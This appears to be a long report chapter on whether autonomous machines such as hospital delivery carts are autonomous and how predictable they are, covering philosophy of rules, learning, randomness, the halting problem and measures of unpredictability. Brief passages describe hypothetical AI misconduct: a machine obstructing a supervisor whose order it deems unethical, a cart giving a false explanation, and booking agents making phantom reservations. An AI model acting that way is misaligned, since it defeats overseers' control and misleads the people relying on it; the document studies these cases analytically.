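Many people argue that no machine is autonomous, because machines only carry out rules someone gave them. In *Machines Do Not Think!*, an article on unmanned aircraft, the German officer Haider (2012) uses a car's navigation system as an example. The system is technically autonomous, since it changes the route by itself if there is a traffic jam or the driver takes a wrong turn. But Haider thinks nobody would call it autonomous, because most people know only the philosophical sense of the word. He argues that a system remains bound to its rules, however complex it is and however broad they are, and that the armed forces should call it "automated".

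Kreowski, a computer scientist, extends the objection to machines that learn. These machines change their own rules, but only when a change looks promising by criteria that people have set. He concludes that people still make the decision to kill when a weapon is autonomous. They make it earlier, during the weapon's development instead of on the battlefield, because engineers program the killing.

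Lenhard reports a similar view from David Mindell, a writer on robots who considers full autonomy a myth. A driverless bus or a factory transporter works within limits that people set, such as a fixed route or a time and place for delivering parts. Mindell adds that only a rock is truly autonomous. Lenhard replies that this standard is hardly suitable, since it also excludes people.

A stricter objection is that autonomy implies qualities that no technology can have. On this view, an autonomous agent has a right to be wrong, which people earn by answering for their actions and understanding what matters in real life. It also means that no outsider can control the agent. This last condition would make any autonomous machine impossible to oversee, but the critics impose it to deny that machines are autonomous at all.

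Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that AI systems are not answerable to others as people are. She draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom a responsible agent takes part in giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who makes a claim in this practice commits to justifying it and recognises that others may ask them to. AI systems, Battaglia argues, process inputs and produce outputs without making any such commitment. AI agents will now explain their actions at length if a user asks, but this does not refute her, since producing a justification is different from being answerable for it. If the supply cart gives a false explanation for an empty cupboard, for example, the hospital will complain to the manufacturer rather than hold the cart answerable.

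A hospital could accept all these objections and still not know how well it can predict what its carts will do. A machine that only carries out given rules may be hard to predict, and Kreowski himself explains one reason. Planning a delivery round is an NP-hard problem, and every known exact method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A cart can visit twenty wards in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. Engineers therefore use shortcuts that work quickly but usually give an inexact answer, and often nobody knows how far it is from the right one. A cart that plans this way follows its given rules at every step, yet the hospital may be unable to say in advance how good its round will be.

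### How far people make their own rules

People did not choose their genes, their upbringing or the laws of physics, so the objection that programs follow rules they were given seems to apply to people as well. One reply to the critics is therefore that humans resemble autonomous programs more than most people assume.

According to this argument, every movement of a human body has physical causes, and there is no evidence that an intention affects them, if "intention" means the conscious experience and not the accompanying brain state. The argument also explains what people mean when they say that someone could have acted otherwise. Suppose a driver crashes while his children are quarrelling in the back seat. Given every fact about that moment, the crash either had to happen or happened by chance, and in neither case did it depend on him. People say he could have avoided it because they consider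 his general skill as a driver and leave out the quarrel. On this account, agency is something people attribute to each other. They already attribute it to organisations, and they could attribute it to machines if that proved useful.

If this argument succeeds, machines cannot be denied autonomy merely because their rules came from outside. But it works by lowering the standard for people. A follower of Kant can accept all the physics and still insist that people, unlike carts, can see themselves as having reasons for what they do. Boden says in *Autonomy & Artificiality* that such comparisons cause unease because AI likens people to computers, which seem capable only of "dead, automatic tin-cannery".

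Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, instead defines a machine's autonomy as control over itself. A footballer taking a free kick controls neither gravity nor the wind, but a skilled one allows for the wind and may even use it to score. The player still controls the kick, even though outside forces affect it. By the same reasoning, a machine could control itself even though someone else wrote its program.

Control of this kind comes in degrees, and Wheeler measures it by three features that he takes from Boden:

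- Experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct the agent's behaviour, so that two agents built alike may come to respond differently to the same thing.
- Those mechanisms arise within the agent instead of being imposed by a designer.
- The agent can reflect on them and change them.

Wheeler illustrates the second feature with a 1987 computer simulation of flocking birds. Each bird followed three rules: keep clear of nearby birds, do not stray too far from them, and match their speed. The birds formed flocks that held together around obstacles, although none of the rules was about flocks. He thinks the superintelligent machines people fear would also need to be able to form their own life plan and revise it in light of experience.

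An agent can control itself and still be predictable. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that one can steer a self-controlling agent by arranging the circumstances to which it predictably responds. For example, a porter can get the route cart to use the east corridor by parking a bed in the west one. Wheeler also observes that an agent may deliberately leave a decision to chance so that a competitor cannot anticipate it. This reason for being unpredictable does not apply to a delivery cart, which has no competitors.

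Behaviour that arises in this way may be harder to explain than to predict. Someone who had watched the simulated birds for a while could expect them to pass the next pillar as a flock. But Ziemke and Sharkey warn that when robots learn, develop or evolve, humans often cannot even interpret the processes that link them to their surroundings.

### Which rules a machine can set

A machine may set its route for a single trip, its subgoals, the policy for choosing between them, or its whole objective, while someone else decides the rest. A policy is a standing rule that covers cases that have not yet come up, such as "restock Ward 6 first on Mondays". The table shows who decides each of these for the three hospital carts.

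| Matter to be settled | Line cart | Route cart | Supply cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Staff, by painting the line | The cart | The cart |
| Next destination | Staff | The porter | The cart |
| Policy for choosing between deliveries | Staff | Staff | The cart, from experience |
| Criteria for revising the policy | Staff | Staff | The manufacturer's engineers |
| Objective | Staff | Staff | Staff |

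The route cart sets routes rather than rules, since each route covers only one trip and the cart plans the next one afresh with the same program. Kreowski's research group has built mathematical models in which "autonomous units" have a similar freedom. Each unit may apply its rules whenever they are applicable, without direct control by the other units, but whoever builds the model sets the rules.

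A machine can also set subgoals without setting rules. For example, a cart could have the same broad instruction as the supply cart but follow fixed restocking rules. It would decide by itself to take saline to Ward 6 at noon, but it would do so by applying a rule that an engineer wrote months earlier.

The supply cart has a better claim to setting rules, because it arrives at a policy and then acts on it. Two identical carts in different hospitals would end up with different policies, and no engineer would have chosen either of them. One could object, with Kreowski, that engineers wrote the criteria by which the cart revises its policy. But those criteria are like a constitution, which determines how a state makes its laws while leaving most of their content open.

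The supply cart is still not autonomous by Kant's standard. It cannot ask whether its policy could be a law for everyone, and it keeps the wards supplied only because staff gave it that objective. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, also require more than policies. They read "self-law" as the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. On their account, an autonomous agent may still depend on others to achieve a goal, or adopt someone else's goal to further its own ends.

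In the theory of Luck and colleagues, goals come from motivations, which are standing desires or preferences. Greed, for instance, is a motivation rather than a goal because it does not specify anything to be achieved, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. This leaves open where the motivations themselves come from. Luck and colleagues suggest regarding them as innate, which in a machine would ordinarily mean that a designer put them there.

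On their account, an observer can also partly predict the goals an agent generates for itself. In one of their examples, an agent's hunger grows the longer it goes without food and falls once it eats. Anyone who knows the agent's motivations and when it last ate can make a fair guess at its next goal.

"Rule-setting" therefore best describes what the supply cart does, because it adopts a standing rule that nobody chose for it to serve an objective it was given. A coding agent does something similar if it writes itself a note to run every test before changing a file, and then follows it. The programmer can read that rule in plain English, whereas the supply cart's rule may be spread over thousands of numbers.

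### From self-made rules to unpredictable conduct

Who made a rule does not directly affect how well other people can foresee its effects. A city that makes its own laws can publish them, and foreign merchants may then find it easier to deal with than a city governed by secret orders from abroad. In Sophocles' Antigone, Antigone tells her sister beforehand that she intends to bury their brother. The king, who does not know of her plan, first suspects that someone has bribed the culprit.

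Setting its own rules makes a machine unpredictable only if outsiders cannot discover those rules, or if the machine changes them faster than outsiders can keep up. Either may be true of a machine that keeps learning, but neither follows from the meaning of "autonomy". A machine may even become easier to predict once it has settled on a rule, like the learning thermostat in a household that keeps regular hours.

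Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that autonomy actually excludes caprice. They think that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence, which is freedom from outside constraints. They agree that merely independent machines are dangerous, since a caregiver robot that finds its own means to its ends might cook its owner's cat for dinner. Autonomy in Kant's tradition, however, carries a constraint within it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

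1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The opening premise rests on a distinction between action and mere behaviour. Everything an agent does has physical causes, but an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons. Chemistry and biology fully explain why a mosquito bites, and it makes no sense to add that the mosquito deliberated. A person's hiccup is also mere behaviour, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action.

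The link with ethics comes from the idea that a good reason for one person is a good reason for anyone in the same position. Someone who lies because it is convenient must therefore accept that everyone may lie when it is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer serve its purpose, so Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons are contradictory. The same argument does not rule out the lies that office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police to avoid giving Anne Frank's family away. Those lies would have served their purpose even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed none of them.

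The third premise is open to doubt. A burglar's wish for money seems to explain a burglary, whether or not burglary would still be profitable if everyone did it. If reasons can explain an action without passing the ethical test, then an autonomous machine could also act unethically.

Suppose, though, that the argument is sound and the hospital acquires a machine that is autonomous in this sense. The staff could rule out that it would deceive them for convenience or break an agreement that a person would have to keep. But ethical principles permit many different actions. It may be acceptable to take saline to either Ward 6 or Ward 9 first, so someone who knew only the machine's principles could not tell which it would do.

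An observer would also need to know the facts the machine acts on. Hooker and Kim describe a nursing-home robot whose patient refuses her medicine and does not want the nurses to know. The robot may normally tell them, because a wish for secrecy is not a plan of action that it could interfere with. But suppose she will become disoriented without the medicine, the nurses keep disoriented patients indoors, and she has a coherent plan to go out despite the risk. Telling the nurses would then violate her autonomy, unless she agreed to such reports when she entered the home. A visitor who understood the robot's ethics perfectly but had not seen the admission papers could easily predict the wrong action.

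Supervisors might be more troubled by another of Hooker and Kim's principles, that a machine does not violate anyone's autonomy if it uses force to prevent only unethical behaviour, as when a robot grabs the arm of someone stealing a phone. By the same reasoning, a machine might obstruct a supervisor whose order it classed as unethical, and a supervisor who saw nothing wrong with the order would not expect this.

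Hooker and Kim treat explainability as part of what autonomy means, because a truly autonomous machine must be able to give a coherent reason for every action. They regard a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, so for the robot to count as autonomous, the network would have to supply reasons along with its choices.

This makes autonomous machines transparent by definition, just as Sparrow's definition makes autonomous weapons partly unpredictable. Neither definition is informative about the machines a hospital can buy. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that building a truly autonomous machine is extremely daunting, and that engineers may manage it only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. They also note that California's autonomous vehicle law defines autonomy as independence, and that an independent machine can ignore any code of ethics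 programmed into it.

Even a machine with explicit rules can be hard to judge, because the judge has to know which rule it is following. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time on trips that are not emergencies. As a general rule, this fails their test, because if every ambulance did it, other drivers would stop giving way. But if the designer writes the rule as many separate instructions, each for one pair of places at one time of day, each instruction passes because it applies too rarely to change how anyone drives. Hooker and Kim insist that the test applies to the general rule behind the instructions. An inspector who can see only the ambulance's journeys must infer that rule from them.

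### Rules learned from examples

Ludwig Wittgenstein showed in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) why working out a rule from behaviour is harder than it seems. He imagines a pupil who has learned to count in twos and does so correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that".

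The philosopher Saul Kripke developed the point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He supposes that someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and invents an operation called "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

A person asked for 68 plus 57 answers 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant quus, an operation that fits every sum they have ever done but gives 5 for this one. Saying that they learned to add by counting two heaps together does not answer the sceptic, who can raise the same doubt about what they meant by "count". How they are disposed to answer does not show what they meant either, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person settles which operation they meant. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, people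 say that someone means addition when that person's answers agree with the community's, and there is no deeper fact about what they mean.

The puzzle contains a modest claim about evidence, that any finite set of examples fits many rules, and a radical claim about meaning, that nothing about a person determines which rule they meant. Philosophers still argue about the radical claim, but the modest one is enough to cause trouble for people who train machines on examples. A network that had learned quus would correctly add all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so a test made up of those sums would not show what the network would do with 68 and 57.

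Wheeler repeats a story, which may be apocryphal, about a program trained on photographs to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the enemy tanks had been photographed under cloudy skies and most of the friendly ones under clear skies, so the program learned to distinguish the skies instead. He also describes a documented case in which Szegedy and colleagues made changes to photographs of cars that were too small for the eye to notice. A network that had correctly recognised the cars classified the altered pictures as "not cars". Engineers can add such pictures to the training set, but Wheeler fears that this is like flattening a lump under a carpet, which then reappears somewhere else.

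None of this makes trained systems erratic. If engineers freeze a network and run it without any random element, it gives a definite answer to 68 plus 57, which they can find by entering the numbers. Kripke's radical claim does not prevent this, because it concerns which answer would be correct by the rule the system was following. Kripke observes that a real calculating machine can break down, so someone has to decide which of its outputs count as malfunctions. Likewise, a hospital needs its own standard of a good delivery before it can say that the supply cart has made a mistake.

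A network's design and training method, as well as its examples, affect which rules it is likely to learn. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a rule with an arbitrary break at 57. Children also learn addition from a limited number of sums, and nearly all of them go on to add large numbers as their teachers do.

The difficulty also arises in machines without autonomy. A machine that sorts parcels by a rule learned from photographs may have learned the wrong rule, even if it only opens one of two flaps. An autonomous cart that plans its route with a hand-written program largely avoids the problem, because engineers can read the rules they wrote.

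An autonomous supply cart's past deliveries can fit more than one rule. Suppose the cart has taken a double load of dressings to the surgical ward before each of the last three holiday weekends. It may have learned to do this before holidays, or whenever many operations are booked. Both rules would have led to the same deliveries in those three weeks. To find out which rule the cart follows, staff would have to see what it does before a holiday weekend with few operations booked.

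## How autonomy makes behaviour harder, or easier, to predict

Autonomous machines often have several features that make them hard to predict, and autonomy may not be responsible for all of them. Many work in surroundings nobody listed in advance, receive goals instead of steps, keep learning after release, take long sequences of actions, deal with other machines that adapt, or use random numbers. The staff's doubt about the dressings, for example, comes from how the supply cart learned its rule, and would remain even if a porter had to approve every trip. One can find out what autonomy itself contributes by comparing machines that differ only in how much they choose for themselves, or by looking for an automatic machine with the same problem.

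### Surroundings that nobody listed

A hospital corridor is equally unpredictable for the line cart and the route cart, but the uncertainty affects the line cart's result and the route cart's actions. If someone unexpectedly leaves a bed across the corridor, the line cart stops and lunch is late, while the route cart makes a detour and lunch arrives. Nobody foresaw the delay or the detour, because nobody foresaw the bed.

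Autonomous machines show this kind of unpredictability partly because of where people use them. Engineers have little reason to put a planning program in a machine that works inside a sealed factory cell, so autonomous machines tend to work in places where events are hard to foresee. Comparing factory robots with driverless taxis would therefore overstate the effect of autonomy, because streets are less predictable than factories whether or not the vehicles are autonomous.

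Machines that rely on trained programs have a further problem with new conditions. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which examines how people can prove that an AI system harmed them, gives two reasons. The training data may not represent the conditions the system meets, especially if these involve many variables and many other agents. The program may also overfit, matching its training examples so closely that it does badly on other cases. Both faults can also occur without autonomy, as with the parcel sorter that learned the wrong rule.

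### Goals given in place of steps

Autonomy makes a machine's actions harder to predict when people specify a goal and let the machine choose the steps. The difficulty increases with the number of good ways to reach the goal. In a building with one corridor and one lift, anyone can predict an autonomous cart's route.

A goal can also lead to surprising outcomes if it does not match what people want, which is one way to get the formally correct but unwanted results that Taddeo and colleagues describe. Suppose the hospital gives the supply cart the goal of keeping as few shelves empty as possible. The cart might take one of Ward 9's two bags of saline to Ward 6, which has none. No shelf would then be empty, but neither ward would have enough saline for the night. The line cart cannot go wrong in this way because it has no goal.

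*Unpredictability of AI* offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
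4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is doubtful because a person of ordinary intelligence could work out each decision by hand, given the program, its inputs and an enormous amount of time. The proof also rules out only complete forecasts. According to the paper, statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

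Even if the proof is correct, it concerns intelligence rather than autonomy. A chess program that only recommends moves to a human player is as hard to predict as one that plays them itself, although the player can refuse a recommendation they did not expect.

### Learning after release

In *Risiken digitaler Systeme* (Risks of Digital Systems), the German legal scholar Zech (2020) considers limited foreseeability the central problem of systems that learn. He treats the ability to learn as autonomy, although he acknowledges that others use the word differently. He adds that, strictly, only the part of a system's rules that neither its programmer nor its trainer determined should be called autonomous.

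Zech argues that learning affects different people's foresight differently. The programmer of a conventional system knows all the rules that govern its behaviour. The programmer of a learning system decides what it is able to learn and may set limits, but a trainer influences what it actually learns. How much influence the trainer has depends on the method:

- In supervised learning, the trainer already knows the rule and supplies labelled examples of it, such as pictures marked "cat" or "dog".
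- In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies unlabelled examples and tells the system whether each of its answers was right.
- In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns that the trainer does not know either.

Zech concludes that learning reduces control for anyone who has no influence over the learning. The supply cart learns on the wards, so the manufacturer's programmers cannot know what it has learned in a hospital they have never visited. A nurse who sees its deliveries every day may predict them better than the programmers, although the programmers would have been better at predicting the line cart.

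A manufacturer can keep more control by freezing a trained system before customers use it. But *Liability regimes in the age of AI* points out that frozen systems can also be unpredictable. They may have overfitted or been trained on unrepresentative data. Some also have an internal state that affects their output, so they may respond differently to the same input. For example, a delivery cart with a frozen system that keeps a tally of the week's deliveries might accept a request for gloves on Monday and refuse the same request on Friday.

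A supply cart with fixed restocking rules would choose its deliveries as freely as one that learns, but its rules would be the same next year as today. An email filter has little autonomy, since it only moves suspect messages to a junk folder, but it learns from every message that its user marks as junk, so nobody can say which messages it will block next year. Learning therefore causes this kind of unpredictability, whether or not a system has much autonomy, unless one defines autonomy as learning.

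### Long chains of actions

AI agents may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and small uncertainties about each step add up. Suppose an observer foresees each step with probability 0.99, and that being right about one step makes it neither more nor less likely that the observer is right about another. The probability of foreseeing a whole sequence of 100 steps is then

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

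If an observer has a 0.99 probability of foreseeing each step, independently of the others, the probability of foreseeing every step is about 0.90 for 10 steps and below 0.01 for 500. To have a 90 per cent chance of foreseeing every step in a sequence of 100, the observer would need to foresee each one with a probability of about 0.999.

The calculation fails if the steps are not independent. Suppose the observer makes mistakes only when a lift is out of service without the observer knowing, which happens on one run in a hundred and changes every step of that run. The observer then foresees 99 per cent of steps and 99 per cent of whole sequences. If instead every run of 100 steps contained exactly one surprise, at a different point each time, the observer would still foresee 99 per cent of steps but never a whole sequence. Accuracy of 99 per cent on single steps is therefore compatible with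 any probability from 0 to 0.99 of foreseeing the whole sequence.

If an observer foresees each step with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance of foreseeing all 100 steps is about 0.37. In practice, one hidden fact often causes several surprises, so this figure is too low. But it is too high if the observer is less accurate about steps further ahead. A supervisor who watches the agent and forecasts each step only after seeing the previous one avoids this loss of accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.99, such a supervisor will be surprised about once in 100 steps, whereas someone who has to approve the whole sequence in advance will probably approve at least one step that the agent does not take.

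The outcome of a task can be easier to predict than the steps an autonomous system takes, because the system may correct its mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with an independent one per cent chance of an error that would spoil the result. Without corrections, the result is right about 37 per cent of the time. If the system finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, the result is right about 90 per cent of the time. How often real systems repair their errors has to be measured.

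An automatic bottling plant goes through thousands of steps an hour, and its operators can foresee nearly all of them. Long sequences become hard to predict when each step is somewhat uncertain, as it is when the machine chooses the steps. Autonomy makes prediction harder still if it means working without a user, because it removes the pauses at which a person could look at what has happened and make a new forecast.

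### Other systems that adapt

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco when three AI booking systems compete for restaurant tables. The systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs respond to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has pursued its objective flawlessly.

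Tests on past bookings would not have revealed this. In the usual mathematical model of a decision-maker, taking an action *a* in a situation *s* leads to a new situation *s′* with a fixed probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Trivedi and colleagues point out that this probability also depends on the system's policy once people and other programs respond to it. Records from before the system's release therefore describe conditions that the release has changed. The researchers consider such responses "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind".

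Two route carts that each move to the emptier of two corridors could end up switching back and forth together. If both are in the east corridor, both move to the west one, which is then more crowded, so both move back. An engineer who had studied only one cart would expect a sensible detour, but an engineer who knew both programs and their timing could predict the repeated switching.

Simple automatic programs can surprise people in this way too. Trivedi and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. US regulators found that one trader's program had been selling at nine per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs traded rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Its rule was simple and fixed, so interaction between programs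 can make behaviour unpredictable without autonomy. Systems that choose or learn their responses are even harder to predict, because a forecaster has more possible responses to consider.

### Built-in randomness

Some programs use random numbers, so nobody can foresee all their intermediate steps. Zech explains that engineers use them to get a result that is still predictable, at least with a certain probability. One example is a standard test for whether a large number is prime. In each round, the program picks a random number and does a calculation with it. A number that is not prime passes a round with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes 20 rounds with a probability of less than one in a trillion, and people can rely on the program's answer.

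The language models in AI agents usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent may act differently when given the same request twice. Engineers can remove this randomness, and the agent will still choose its own actions. A music player on shuffle is random but not autonomous. Autonomy therefore neither requires randomness nor produces it. Randomness may even make behaviour more stable overall, and Zech mentions research into whether random inputs have this effect on neural networks.

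### Why deterministic systems can still surprise people

A system without any randomness is deterministic, so it behaves in the same way whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. People may still be unable to predict its behaviour. Taddeo and colleagues consider only whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome at deployment, not whether it follows logically from how the system works.

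Missing information can make an autonomous system hard to predict. Suppose a cart turns left at a junction if its battery is more than half full, and right otherwise. To a porter who cannot see the battery level, the cart seems to turn either way for no reason. If the manufacturer adds a battery gauge, the porter can predict every turn.

Even a good measurement may not be enough, because small errors can grow. Zech notes that a program with fixed rules can behave unexpectedly when it runs repeatedly on its own results, since a tiny difference in the input may greatly change its behaviour. If an error of one millimetre doubled with every manoeuvre, it would exceed a metre after ten manoeuvres and a kilometre after twenty. A cart can prevent this by checking its position against a map. Its timetable is more easily disrupted, because a cart that reaches the lift one second late may have to wait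 behind a queue of beds.

An observer may also know everything about a system and still have no quicker way to predict its behaviour than to follow it step by step. Zech's example is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of squares that all start white. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. It wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a 104-step cycle that takes it away along a diagonal. The ant is completely automatic, yet few people who read its rules would expect this cycle.

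*Unpredictability of AI* cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. It also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one ignores small-scale details. Hospital staff can often ignore such details in a meal-delivery robot, because they need to know whether lunch will arrive, not where each wheel will be.

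### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out predicting what AI systems will do. They rely on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936, now usually stated in terms of the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone wrote a checking program that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

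Rice's theorem extends this result to almost everything we might want to know about what programs do. As *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) puts it, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, not how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. It starts with one program that may or may not halt and a second that has the property in question. A third program runs the first and, if that finishes, does what the second does. If the first never finishes, the third computes nothing. One can assume that a program that computes nothing lacks the property, since otherwise the argument can be reversed. The third program therefore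 has the property exactly when the first halts, so a method that could always detect the property would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A similar construction works for dangerous actions. If an engineer writes a program that runs some calculation and then drives a cart into an operating theatre, the cart enters only if the calculation finishes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with this reduction of the halting problem to harmful action. Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, and the paper extends the limits to a program's observable behaviour while it runs.

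These results are about methods that have to work for all programs, whether they run a payroll, a lift or an AI agent, so they do not make autonomous systems a special case. Kang and Kim (2026) also explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that it may still be possible to prove a particular program safe, even though no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

The symbols in their title stand for two kinds of statement. "This program is unsafe" is a Σ₁ statement, which a single harmful run is enough to establish. "This program is safe" is a Π₁ statement, which covers every possible run, so no list of passed tests can establish it unless the list is known to be complete. A proof can cover every run by using an invariant, which is a property that meets three conditions:

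- It holds in every state in which the system can start.
- No step the system takes can destroy it.
- It rules out the harm in question.

For the line cart, the invariant could be "the cart is on the painted line". Staff place the cart on the line each morning, and from then on it either follows the line or stops. The line does not enter an operating theatre, so the cart will never enter one, however long it runs.

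Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so engineers could in principle check them all. This is easy for a thermostat with 10 bits, which has at most 1,024 states. But one kilobyte of memory allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ states, so engineers usually need a proof that does not require checking each one. They can make proofs easier by restricting how they write programs. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which make certain properties checkable but reduce flexibility.

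Kang and Kim acknowledge that some safe programs have no proof in a given formal theory, and that a proof may hold for a model of a system but not for the system people deploy. Autonomy matters for the second limitation. The proof about the line cart needs very few assumptions about the hospital, whereas a proof that the route cart will never block a fire exit would need a description of everything that might stop or divert it, which is hard to write for conditions nobody has listed. This difficulty comes from the cart's surroundings and the program's complexity, so it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

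### Varying actions to keep outcomes steady

A machine's freedom to vary its actions can also make its outcomes more predictable. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, expressed this idea in his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different possibilities. A regulator has a set of responses to a set of disturbances, and each pairing produces an outcome. Ashby assumed that the regulator can match its response to the disturbance, and that if it always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

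Suppose a regulator faces eight disturbances and has four responses. Two disturbances can lead to the same outcome only if the regulator responds to them differently. It can therefore bring at most four disturbances to any one outcome, so the eight disturbances lead to at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes. With one response there would be eight outcomes, and with eight responses there might be just one.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the website Principia Cybernetica, gives the general form, in which logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

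*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V*(*E*) is the variety of outcomes, *V*(*D*) the variety of disturbances and *V*(*R*) the variety of responses. *K* is the variety that passive buffering absorbs without any response, as when a ward's reserve stock makes a short delay harmless. Without buffering, the minimum variety of outcomes in the example is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes.

Suppose each of the hospital's carts leaves the stores between zero and seven whole minutes late, with all eight delays equally likely. The line cart has only one route, so it arrives as late as it left. The route cart can take that route or one of three others, which save one, two and three minutes. The table shows one way it could choose.

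| Minutes late on leaving | Line cart: minutes late on arrival | Route cart: minutes saved | Route cart: minutes late on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

A nurse who does not know when the carts left can be certain of the line cart's route, but has only a one in eight chance of guessing its arrival time. The route cart's route is harder to predict, with a one in four chance of guessing it, but its arrival time is easier to predict, with a one in two chance.

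The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but does not determine whether they are good. Most hospitals would rather have the route cart save as much time as needed, up to three minutes. It would then arrive between zero and four minutes late, with five possible arrival times instead of two, but never later than before and often sooner.

More freedom does not make a machine more predictable if the machine uses it badly. If the route cart picked one of its four routes at random, it could arrive anywhere from three minutes early to seven minutes late. It would then have eleven possible arrival times, compared with the line cart's eight, so both its route and its delivery times would be less predictable than the line cart's. The same could happen if its clock failed and it could no longer measure how late it was.

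Automatic machines can also steady an outcome by varying what they do, as a thermostat does when it switches a boiler on and off. If engineers can list all eight delays and store a response to each in an automatic cart's memory, the cart will do as well as one that plans for itself. Autonomy has an advantage when something happens that the engineers did not list. If a burst pipe floods the main corridor, a cart that can plan a new route may still deliver lunch, although nobody could have predicted which way it would go.

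## How predictability is measured and what the measurements show

In the late-cart example, the route cart's path was harder to guess than the line cart's, but its arrival time was easier. To compare real machines this way, researchers need to measure how well someone can foresee what a machine does. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster in a given class can reach when forecasting the system's results within a given budget. The budget may limit the forecaster's data, time, memory or computing power.

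### The definition

For a system that keeps no memory of earlier tasks, the formula is

*Q*(*p*, *E*, *F*) = the minimum, over all *p̂* in *F*, of the average of *S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)

The vertical bar means "given". The other symbols have these meanings:

- *Q* is the unpredictability.
- *i*, *s* and *u* are a task, a system and a user, such as a journey, a driverless car and its passenger. *E* describes how often each combination of them occurs.
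- *V* is the validity of the result, meaning how correct, safe or otherwise good it is, and *v* is the value it turns out to have. For a journey, *v* could be 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 if it does not.
- *p* is the true probability of each result, and *p̂* is a forecaster's estimate of it.
- *F* is the class of forecasters that the budget allows.
- *S* is a scoring rule, which turns each forecast into an error. The rule should be "proper", which means that forecasters expect the lowest error when they state the probabilities they really believe.

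The Brier score is a common proper scoring rule for results that are either good or bad. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a good result and the actual result, which is coded as 1 if good and 0 if bad. A forecaster who gives a car a 0.9 chance of arriving safely gets a score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

Because the formula includes *F*, the same system can be more unpredictable for one person than for another, such as a visitor and an engineer. A forecaster with an unlimited budget could reach an error of zero if the system and its surroundings involve no randomness, but some error remains if they do. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.7. The best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average error is 0.21.

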